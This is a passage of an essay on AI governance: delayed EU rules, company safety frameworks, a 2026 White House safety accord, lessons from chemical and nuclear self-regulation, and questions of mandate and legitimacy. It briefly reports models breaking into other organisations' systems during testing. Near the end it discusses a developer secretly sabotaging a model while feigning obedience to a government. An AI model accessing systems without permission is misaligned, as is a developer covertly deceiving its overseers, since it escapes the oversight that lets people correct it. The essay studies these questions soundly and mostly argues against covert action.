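
The high-risk duties will take even longer. The amendment moved them from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An employer's screening software will therefore come under the rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

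Fast-moving technology only partly explains this. It forced legislators to rewrite the Act in 2023, but the high-risk duties were delayed mostly because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and because companies lobbied for more time. The content of those duties has aged quite well, since software that unfairly rejects older applicants does much the same harm whether its model dates from 2021 or 2026.

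### How a company's choice becomes the default

In the meantime, companies wrote their own rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework from a leading AI developer, setting out which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes the same requirement. California and New York have since passed laws that make frameworks compulsory for large developers.

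Companies also wrote documents on how models should behave before regulators asked for them. Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model Claude in May 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later. Both set out the principles a model should follow and what it should refuse to do. The EU's code now asks developers to give regulators a "model specification" that contains much of the same information.

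Legislators have practical reasons to copy companies' own rules. They need a definition of good practice, and the only tested one is what the leading companies already do. Those companies also won't fight hard against a rule they already follow. But a law that copies a company's format tends to keep its omissions. California requires a framework but lets each developer set the thresholds at which a model's abilities would count as dangerous. Officials could set the thresholds instead, but the companies have most of the evidence they would need.

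METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, helped the companies develop the idea of safety frameworks, and the British government asked developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. But the companies had the advantage of writing the first full text.

People with no product to sell can also do this. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed that website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. No law required anyone to respect it, but most search engines did. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open association of engineers that writes internet standards, published it as a formal standard. AI developers who sign the EU's code of practice now commit to obeying these files when they collect training data. In Green's terms, the rule began with entrepreneurial authority and gained official backing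 about thirty years later.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules when the rules become inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Both companies had a reasonable argument, since a careful developer that stops may only let a careless one take the lead. But this means a company may keep a safety promise only as long as its rivals make the same one.

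### Leung's case for leadership by companies

In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung, then an AI governance researcher at Oxford, gave the best-known argument for letting companies go first. She defines governance as any norms, processes and institutions that steer a group towards solving a shared problem, so a common safety test counts as well as a statute. She argues that states are badly equipped to lead while AI governance is taking shape, that AI companies are better placed, and that companies have good enough incentives to lead in the public interest.

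Her case against states is that AI is a global problem and their jurisdiction is national. She also argues that their laws treat technology as fixed and so go out of date. Finally, she says governments lack the expertise to handle uncertainty about AI, which leads them either to clamp down out of fear or to act too late.

But governments don't have to keep up with a technology to govern it. Kim describes how, when genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to prove safety, without trying to match the pace of the laboratories. One reader of Leung's talk similarly objected that good regulation can set broad goals and leave experts to fill in the details, or make named executives legally responsible. The reader cited the British regulators of fertility treatment and nuclear power.

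Leung uses biotechnology as an example of poor regulation, by which she means regulation that costs companies a lot. But a rule can be expensive for companies and still be worth having. A better reply is that a new crop takes years to develop and then stays the same, while AI developers keep changing their models. Governments can also hire experts. In 2023, Britain set up a public institute to test AI models and recruited researchers from the leading companies. Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer.

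The premise that companies are better placed is strongest when it comes to knowledge. Developers see test results before anyone else, so they can adapt a rule to what a model does. They also operate worldwide, and Leung thinks this lets them avoid the mismatch between national governments and a global problem.

But the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed noted that a company with the best information can release it selectively. A global company also has no power over other global companies. OpenAI could adopt a rule in every country, but it can't make DeepSeek follow it. Much of the problem AI governance has to solve is competition between developers, each of which worries that it will lose the lead if it is cautious. A state can at least bind every company that sells in its market.

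On incentives, Leung assumes only that companies want profit. She gives three reasons why profit might lead them to behave well:

- **Avoiding costly regulation.** A company that fixes a problem early may spare itself a badly designed law. The company could also spend the money on lobbying against the law, though, as Leading the Future's donors did. And the incentive disappears if nobody expects a law.
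- **Public opinion.** Customers and employees can punish a company, as Google found in 2018 when its staff objected to military work. This works for harms that people notice and can trace to one company. Leung concedes that such pressure sometimes fails, and that some companies escape attention altogether.
- **Survival.** Companies need functioning markets and a stable society, so they should want to avoid an AI catastrophe. But every company benefits from a catastrophe avoided, including those that spent nothing on avoiding it, while the careful company bears the whole cost of its own delay.

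Leung also points out that companies have led before. Firms that make custom DNA began screening orders for dangerous sequences, and US government policy followed a couple of years later. Companies such as IBM developed early encryption products that became American standards.

Neither precedent is quite as favourable as she suggests. Companies supplied the engineering in both cases, but the government's 2010 policy on DNA synthesis was only guidance, and a firm that preferred not to screen could carry on selling. IBM's cipher became a federal standard in 1977 because the government had publicly asked for proposals in 1973, and the National Security Agency influenced the design.

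Leung doesn't claim that companies are enough. She says that only states can legislate and that independent groups often have to check compliance. She also said she hadn't worked out what recourse the public should have if a company's choices went wrong. Her prediction about who would write the first rules for AI has held up well, but the Trump administration is now testing whether companies keep such rules when doing so goes against their interests.

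### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

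The agreement asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
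4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The concern about models breaking into systems came from actual incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The agreement's coverage of training is also a strength, because some of the incidents involved models that the public could not yet use.

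The agreement creates no legal duties and names no penalty or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. According to the agreement's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But Trump promised the same day that he would never stifle AI's growth, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. That weakens the first of Leung's incentives, because companies have less reason to head off federal regulation if the president has ruled it out.

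Amodei said at the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told them that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he calls the commitment a positive step in many ways and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open.

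In July, the companies' leaders had each published a plan for regulating AI. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about Washington's role, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. The less ambitious September agreement includes independent auditors but no US-led body.

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of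 models (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force had already told AI companies to report and fix incidents of rogue behaviour, again without naming a penalty, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

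| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

With these dates, outsiders can catch a company that does nothing. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has an auditor. The dates are much less useful for judging how good the audits are. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, so outsiders may never learn what the auditor found. The companies also set their own minimum standards. The agreement says they will meet regularly to set common standards, which would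 make it much easier to compare audits.

Other governments have been collecting promises as well. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising mechanisms for shutting systems down. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In December, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, several developers accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Anthropic and OpenAI have now signed all three. Companies can easily sign pledges that nobody checks, so the number of pledges is little evidence of how they behave.

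### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules. The best-studied example is in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws and the loss of public trust, and in 1989 their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and openness with their neighbours. For more than a decade the association required no outside inspection, and it did not expel companies that ignored the codes.

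Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories had to file with the government from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They then compared members of the association with other chemical companies, allowing for size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

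King and Lenox suggest that poor performers could use the programme as cover. A company could show the logo to its neighbours and regulators whether or not it changed anything. But members and non-members may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. Companies with old plants, for example, might have been both more likely to join and slower to improve. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on almost 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and a statistical method meant to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, during a period when pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year.

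The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership made an accident roughly two-thirds less likely. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while lawful pollution mostly harms other people. If that is right, self-regulation should do most to prevent harms that fall on the company itself.

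American nuclear power companies did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team of experienced staff, many from other power companies, to inspect each plant for around two weeks and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades but announces them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so a chief executive with a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when setting premiums.

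Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, fell from about seven a year for the average American reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period and operators also gained experience.

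Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO depended on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner did little. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Criticism from other nuclear companies became much more persuasive once the owner saw that the government would close the plant.

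### How AI companies have kept their promises

The closest test of the September agreement is a set of eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to President Biden in July 2023. These included outside testing before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies joined later. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the commitments into a detailed checklist and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item.

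| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest-scoring company | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | Just over 50% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero on protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves in detail, so the 17% probably understates the protection in place. But with so little disclosed, the public can't tell whether most of the companies kept that promise. The scores also can't show what the commitments achieved, because OpenAI might have done the same work without signing anything.

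The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By late 2025 METR had found published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed. Google had one, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had led people to expect, and published the report some weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking its word, but it suffered no penalty beyond some bad publicity.

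The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades developers more broadly on safety. In July 2025 its panel of experts gave Anthropic the best overall mark of seven companies, a C+, and gave none of them more than a D for planning how to keep control of AI as capable as people. These marks depend on the panel's judgment, and a group with other priorities would probably have graded differently. The differences between companies are more informative than the marks. The careful developers do noticeably more than the others, and the promises have not brought the others up to their level.

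### When self-regulation works

The chemical and nuclear cases differ in several ways that could explain their results. Two industries are too few to establish which of the differences mattered most, but Rees's history and the chemical studies suggest these:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the rest | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat |
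| Somebody outside the company inspects it | Yes, about every two years | No | Promised, with no common standard yet |
| Poor performers pay a price | Yes, through insurance and pressure from other chief executives | No | Only bad publicity |
| A regulator can step in | Yes, it can shut a plant | Yes, but much of the pollution was lawful | In some places |
| Members don't compete for customers | Mostly | No | No |

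Trump's remark about companies policing each other relies on the first condition and has some truth to it. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models, they all came under pressure. But an AI developer might also gain customers from a rival's accident, whereas a nuclear operator in the 1980s could only lose from one. Companies will confront each other over safety only when the threat to the industry is severe, and no AI accident has yet come close to Three Mile Island.

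Competition is probably the hardest condition to fix. Most American power companies had regional monopolies when INPO began, so an engineer from one could study another's control room without learning anything that would win customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic could learn a great deal that would help OpenAI compete. AI developers therefore need inspectors who work for none of them, which costs more and loses some of the expertise that made INPO's teams credible. Antitrust law is another obstacle. Rivals may share safety information, but an agreement to delay new products could be illegal even if the delay improved safety.

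The developers do have one advantage over the chemical industry, which is that there are fewer of them. The chemical industry had hundreds of companies, while the September agreement needed only six signatories. A small group can notice when a member breaks a commitment, and each member knows that its own conduct affects whether the others keep theirs.

Inspection and penalties are easier to add. The companies could agree on one standard for their auditors and publish the results, and an insurer could charge more to those that did badly. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a strong one for American stockbrokers, called FINRA. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from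 the business, and the Commission must approve its rules. These penalties work because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. Without a similar law for AI, a developer expelled from an AI version could keep selling its models.

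## When influence without a mandate is objectionable

People who object to the influence of private organisations often treat three complaints as one: that the organisation has no mandate, that it answers to nobody, and that it decides badly. A mandate is permission to decide from people who have the right to give it, such as voters or a legislature. An AI developer could keep every safety promise it makes and still face the objection that it has no mandate.

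Any of these complaints can be true without the others. American federal judges have a mandate, because an elected president and Senate appointed them, but they are very hard to remove. Greenpeace has no mandate to speak for the oceans, but its donors can stop funding it. An elected government has a mandate and answers to voters, but it can still start a disastrous war.

The complaints also need different remedies. An outside auditor may help a developer make better decisions and help others hold it to account, but can't give the developer a mandate. Someone who defends the Gates Foundation by citing the number of children its vaccines saved has answered only the complaint about bad decisions.

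### Who can penalise a foundation, a campaign group or a developer

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met those standards, and penalise them if they haven't. Both sides have to recognise the standards and the right to judge. By this definition, a country that threatens its neighbour with war constrains the neighbour but doesn't hold it to account.

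Accountability also comes after the fact. Impeachment punishes a president who has already done wrong, whereas a veto stops a bad law before it takes effect. The threat of punishment may deter irreversible harm, but accountability can do little once that harm has happened. It therefore protects less well against a developer that releases a dangerous model for download than against one that overcharges its customers.

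People disagree about who has the right to judge an organisation. Under what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model, that right belongs to whoever gave the organisation its power, while under the participation model it belongs to whoever the organisation affects. The World Bank answers closely to the governments that fund it and much less to poor people in the countries where it lends, so its officials can be right that it is accountable under the first model, and its critics can be right that it falls short under the second. The delegation model is not much help with companies and campaign groups, because no public body gave them their influence.

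Grant and Keohane describe seven mechanisms of accountability and discuss how they bind campaign groups and companies. Foundations and AI developers fit into the same scheme:

| Mechanism | Foundation | Campaign group | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: superiors penalise staff | Yes, but the donor may be the superior | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisory: another body oversees the organisation | Tax authorities, on narrow duties | Tax authorities, on narrow duties | Regulators, in some places |
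| Fiscal: funders withdraw money | Hardly, once it has an endowment | Strong, especially with a few large donors | Investors, while it needs new money |
| Legal: courts | Narrow | Mostly fraud and defamation | Broader, and growing |
| Market: customers and investors leave | None | Donors can choose another group | Strong |
| Peer: similar organisations stop cooperating | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak, because they compete |
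| Reputation: the public thinks less of it | Some | Strong | Strong for well-known companies |

The foundation has the fewest people who can penalise it. The political theorist Rob Reich points out in Boston Review that nobody can vote the Gateses out or stop buying their product, and that grantees have little reason to criticise them. *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply in Boston Review by someone who had recently gone to work for a foundation, defines accountability as vulnerability to other people's opinions and possible control. By that definition foundations are quite accountable, since they worry about irritated legislators and the tax authorities. Rich individuals who spend their own money face fewer limits and disclose less than foundations do.

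The comparison with rich individuals is fair, but the definition is too loose. A foundation that avoids controversial subjects because it fears Congress may still owe no explanation to the villagers whose clinic it has stopped funding.

Campaign groups depend on being believed. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic, contained 5,000 tons of oil. Its campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation, but Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. A small group might not have survived such a mistake. Grant and Keohane conclude that such constraints are strong when a campaign group is weak, but lessen as it gains power.

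An AI developer's customers and investors can punish it quickly, but mostly for things that affect them. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a company gains at outsiders' expense. A bank that dislikes Claude can switch to another model, but a hospital patient whose records a criminal steals with Claude's help has to go to court or persuade a politician.

### The democratic argument

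The complaint about mandates rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People affected by a decision should have a say in it.
2. AI developers, large foundations and similar organisations make decisions that affect nearly everyone.
3. Most of the people affected have no say in those decisions.

If all three are true, the organisations are making decisions they have no right to make alone.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces the idea with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if American voters approved the project, the people suffering the storms would have had no say. The political scientist Robert Dahl stated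 the principle only for governments, but many recent writers extend it to companies and philanthropies.

If everyone affected by a decision had a right to take part in it, far too many people would have a say. Grant and Keohane note that anyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who all want to marry the same woman. Her choice will affect them greatly, but they have no right to take part in it.

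Another principle gives a say only to people who are subject to the laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, think that even its best version has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it. Relying on the all-subjected principle alone would also make the democratic argument too easy to dismiss. Companies and foundations have no jurisdiction, so nobody is subject to their laws, and the principle would imply that the billionaire in Texas owes the rest of the world nothing.

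Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a "tripwire". If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no way to influence it, that is a reason to investigate and perhaps to give them a say. This could be a hearing, or a rule that the decision-maker must consider the effects on them, rather than a vote. This version of the principle seems right, but it no longer implies that an organisation lacks legitimacy whenever it affects people who didn't choose it.

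The premise that these organisations make the decisions is truer of some kinds of influence than others. When FIFA demanded beer in Brazil's stadiums, Brazil's Congress still had to vote. If a lobbyist persuades an official who was free to refuse, the decision was made by someone with a mandate, and any complaint has to be about the lobbyist's methods. But a developer decides for itself when to release a model and what the model will refuse to do, and Elon Musk decided whether Starlink would cover Crimea. The democratic argument is therefore stronger against companies that act before rules exist, or that control something governments need, than against lobbying, although lobbying gets more public criticism.

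Whether the people affected have a say depends on where they live. Americans can elect a Congress that regulates OpenAI, though it has been slow to do so. Kenyans can't vote for Congress, and Grant and Keohane warn that democracies are biased against noncitizens. Kenya can regulate what OpenAI sells there, but has little influence over what the company builds in California. Stricter American regulation would give Americans more control over the company without giving Kenyans any.

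### Expertise, consent and bad governments

Developers and their supporters often reply that AI is too technical for outsiders to decide about. The philosopher David Estlund calls this kind of reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he responded to the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more political power than other voters. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, though not necessarily to people with crazy views.

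Caplan answered, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", provided it is true. This has some force where everyone agrees on the goal and experts know how to reach it. Few people, for example, want a vote on how to build a bridge. But Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, observes that political decisions often concern complex questions on which nobody has robust enough expertise. AI developers know more than anyone about how their models perform on tests, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept in return for faster medical research.

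Developers also help create the impression that only they can be trusted with the technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays about AI's future that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei published within weeks of each other in 2024. Both men rejected the role of prophet but made sweeping predictions, treated advanced AI as more or less inevitable, and implied that companies like theirs were indispensable. A close reading of two essays can't show that readers believed them, and a chief executive could sincerely hold these views. But the essays are a reason to check claims of expertise against what outsiders can verify.

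Another reply is that people consent to a company's decisions by using its products. This works reasonably well for choices that affect only the user, such as how chatty a model is, if the user can easily switch to another. Consent doesn't cover a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects, or an employee whose manager requires the software. Nor does a ChatGPT subscription authorise OpenAI's president to spend money on elections. Consent also counts for less when people have poor alternatives, as when Ukraine's army accepted Starlink's terms in the middle of an invasion. Joseph Carens makes this point about migrant workers, writing that desperate people "will agree to almost anything", in a chapter of Fung and Gray (2024), *Membership within and beyond Borders*.

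The reply that points to governments' own failings is the hardest to answer. Majorities give orders too, and in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) Caplan asks whether doing so without knowing better is even more arrogant. Reich criticises foundations but thinks their freedom from voters and customers can be useful. They can pay for things only a minority wants, and for long experiments that a politician facing re-election would avoid. He accepts that the results will reflect rich people's preferences, but thinks this may be better than having nothing to temper government orthodoxy.

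Reich's defence suits experiments that are small compared with what the state does and that others can copy or drop. For example, American foundations helped to start public libraries, and governments later paid for them because voters wanted them. The defence applies much less well to decisions that commit everyone. According to *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, the political philosopher Lechterman holds that private bodies should not decide matters of basic justice even if they would do it well. Even if one rejects that view, bad government is a reason to have some counterweight, but not a reason to let whichever company is richest provide it.

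### Whether companies can give themselves a mandate

Companies sometimes answer the democratic argument by promising to make AI governance more democratic. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that companies lack the right kind of authority to do this. AI companies have epistemic authority, because people trust them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and market authority, which comes from their economic position. Market authority is mostly power rather than authority, since Microsoft's investments can influence governments whether or not anyone accepts the company's right to decide.

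Neither kind allows a company to decide on other people's behalf. To do that, a company would have to be what Erman and Furendal call a "democratic agent", authorised either directly by voters, like the European Parliament, or by a body that voters chose. A company can at most be an "agent of democracy", which strengthens values such as transparency and accountability without a mandate. This has some value if the company is sincere, but publishing more information doesn't bring the company closer to a mandate.

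States do give some non-state organisations a mandate. The Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross the task of monitoring how states apply the laws of war. Erman and Furendal think technology companies are unlikely to get one, because states usually delegate to organisations with moral authority, whose missions people widely regard as good. They may be too pessimistic about narrow tasks. Jessica Green gives the example of carbon offsets, where states delegated the checking to private firms. States could likewise authorise a company to test AI models under supervision, but the mandate would cover only the testing.

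Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar conclusion by following Weber's tradition, which calls power legitimate when the people subject to it widely think it is exercised rightfully. Abiri's main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram and publishes its reasons. Such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary and help justify how Meta moderates speech, but they do not justify Meta having so much control over speech.

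Abiri extends this to the constitutions that developers write for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an experimental model. The exercise let outsiders contribute, but Anthropic chose to hold it and was free to ignore the result.

Abiri would have institutions that the public already recognises write such rules. A legislature or agency, perhaps helped by a representative panel of citizens, would adopt a model's constitution in public, give its reasons and revise it regularly. Countries could add their own rules to a common text. This would supply the missing mandate, at least in a democracy, but in a dictatorship the recognised institutions might use the rules to stop the model from criticising the president.

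Judging legitimacy by what people believe doesn't solve that problem. Abiri cites survey research in China that found people considered policies more legitimate when officials followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship and there were no independent courts. People's belief that a rule is legitimate may predict whether they will resist it, but it doesn't show that they ought to accept it.

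### Ruggie's objection to "sphere of influence"

Many people would say that an organisation with great influence has a duty to use it well. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, took roughly this view in 2000 when it asked them to support human rights within their "sphere of influence". It pictured this sphere as a set of concentric circles, with employees at the centre, followed by suppliers, the market, the community and governments. A later UN draft would have turned this request into legal duties, limited by a company's influence much as a state's duties are limited by its jurisdiction.

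John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, rejected influence as a basis for corporate responsibility. Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”*, argues that "influence" conflates impact, the harm that a company's own activities and relationships cause, with leverage, its ability to change what somebody else does. Companies are responsible for their impact, but basing responsibility on leverage assumes that whoever can act ought to act. It would make companies answerable for abuses they had no part in. It would also invite manipulation, because a government could neglect its duties in the hope that public pressure would make a company perform them.

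Ruggie adds that it isn't desirable for companies to act wherever they have influence, "particularly over Governments". The underlying reason, according to his main report to the UN Human Rights Council that year, is that companies are specialised economic bodies, not democratic institutions serving the public interest. If duties grew with influence, a company that became powerful enough would acquire something like a government's job without anyone having assigned it.

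Ruggie counts lobbying and other political activity among a company's own activities, so a developer that lobbies successfully against a safety rule has to consider who may get hurt as a result.

Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, thinks Ruggie went too far. Wood argues that a company should use its leverage if the threat to human rights is substantial and the company has a morally significant connection to the victim or the abuser and can make a difference at modest cost. Suppose a government that buys a developer's software jails a journalist without trial. The developer didn't contribute to the jailing, but on Wood's view it should probably protest.

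The UN's final principles of 2011 are slightly closer to Wood's position. Shift's *Pillar 2* explains that companies should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through their business relationships, even if they didn't contribute to it. That would include harm to the journalist if the police had used the developer's software to find them. Wood's broader rule seems right for a protest against a particular abuse, but it would be a poor justification for a company to manage a country's human rights policy, because the more leverage the company had, the more it would be deciding for people who never chose it.

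### A careful company and a reckless government

The democratic argument still holds, but only as a matter of degree. Private influence is more objectionable the more an organisation decides for others instead of persuading someone who has a mandate, the more serious and lasting the possible harm to outsiders, and the harder it is for them to find out about a decision, object to it and get it reversed. These criteria don't depend on whether the organisation has good aims, so the same standard should apply to organisations one likes and dislikes.

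Suppose an elected government orders a developer to remove a model's safeguards and release it for anyone to download. The company's tests show that the model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Ministers have seen the results but want faster economic growth before the next election. The government is deciding badly and the company is right, even though only the government has a mandate.

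The company may refuse openly, publish its reasons, go to court and accept the penalty if it loses. It is then mainly deciding about its own conduct. Everyone can see what it has done, and the government can look for another supplier, as the Defense Department did after Anthropic refused its terms. But the company must not pretend to obey while sabotaging the model, or threaten to switch off hospitals' software until ministers give in. In either case it would be making policy for the whole country, and nobody could object to the sabotage because nobody would know about it.

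Refusal is harder to justify if the company is the only supplier, because its refusal then decides the outcome. On the other hand, a virus would spread abroad, and the government's mandate came only from its own voters. This weakens the government's claim to decide, but it doesn't give that claim to the company, which people abroad didn't choose either.

If open refusal failed and only secret sabotage could prevent a pandemic, most people would probably excuse the sabotage, as they would excuse someone who broke into a house to put out a fire. But they would expect the company to admit it afterwards, and they wouldn't give it general permission to sabotage. Such permission would be dangerous because the company would decide what counted as reckless, and companies often have a financial interest in thinking badly of their regulators.

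Suppose another developer thinks the government is far too cautious because it has banned a model that could speed up cancer research. This company may also criticise the ban and challenge it in court, but it must not secretly release the model. Anyone who would allow the careful company to deceive the government as a matter of policy has to explain why this one should not be allowed to do the same.

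### A safety charity and an industry lobby

Suppose a charity wants compulsory safety tests for AI and an industry association opposes them. Each has $20 million, nearly all from two donors. Each pays for advisers in legislators' offices, funds research that is likely to support its case, and runs advertisements that attack a hostile legislator without ever mentioning AI.

The charity has no more of a mandate than the association, and both answer mainly to two donors. *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (Saunders-Hastings, 2018) argues that rich people's influence can be undemocratic even when they are public-spirited. The association's members stand to profit from weak rules, so officials have good reason to be more sceptical of its evidence. But that affects whether its advice is sound, not whether it has a mandate. The charity can be wrong too, and its staff might find it hard to admit that AI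 is safer than they thought, since their jobs depend on the danger.

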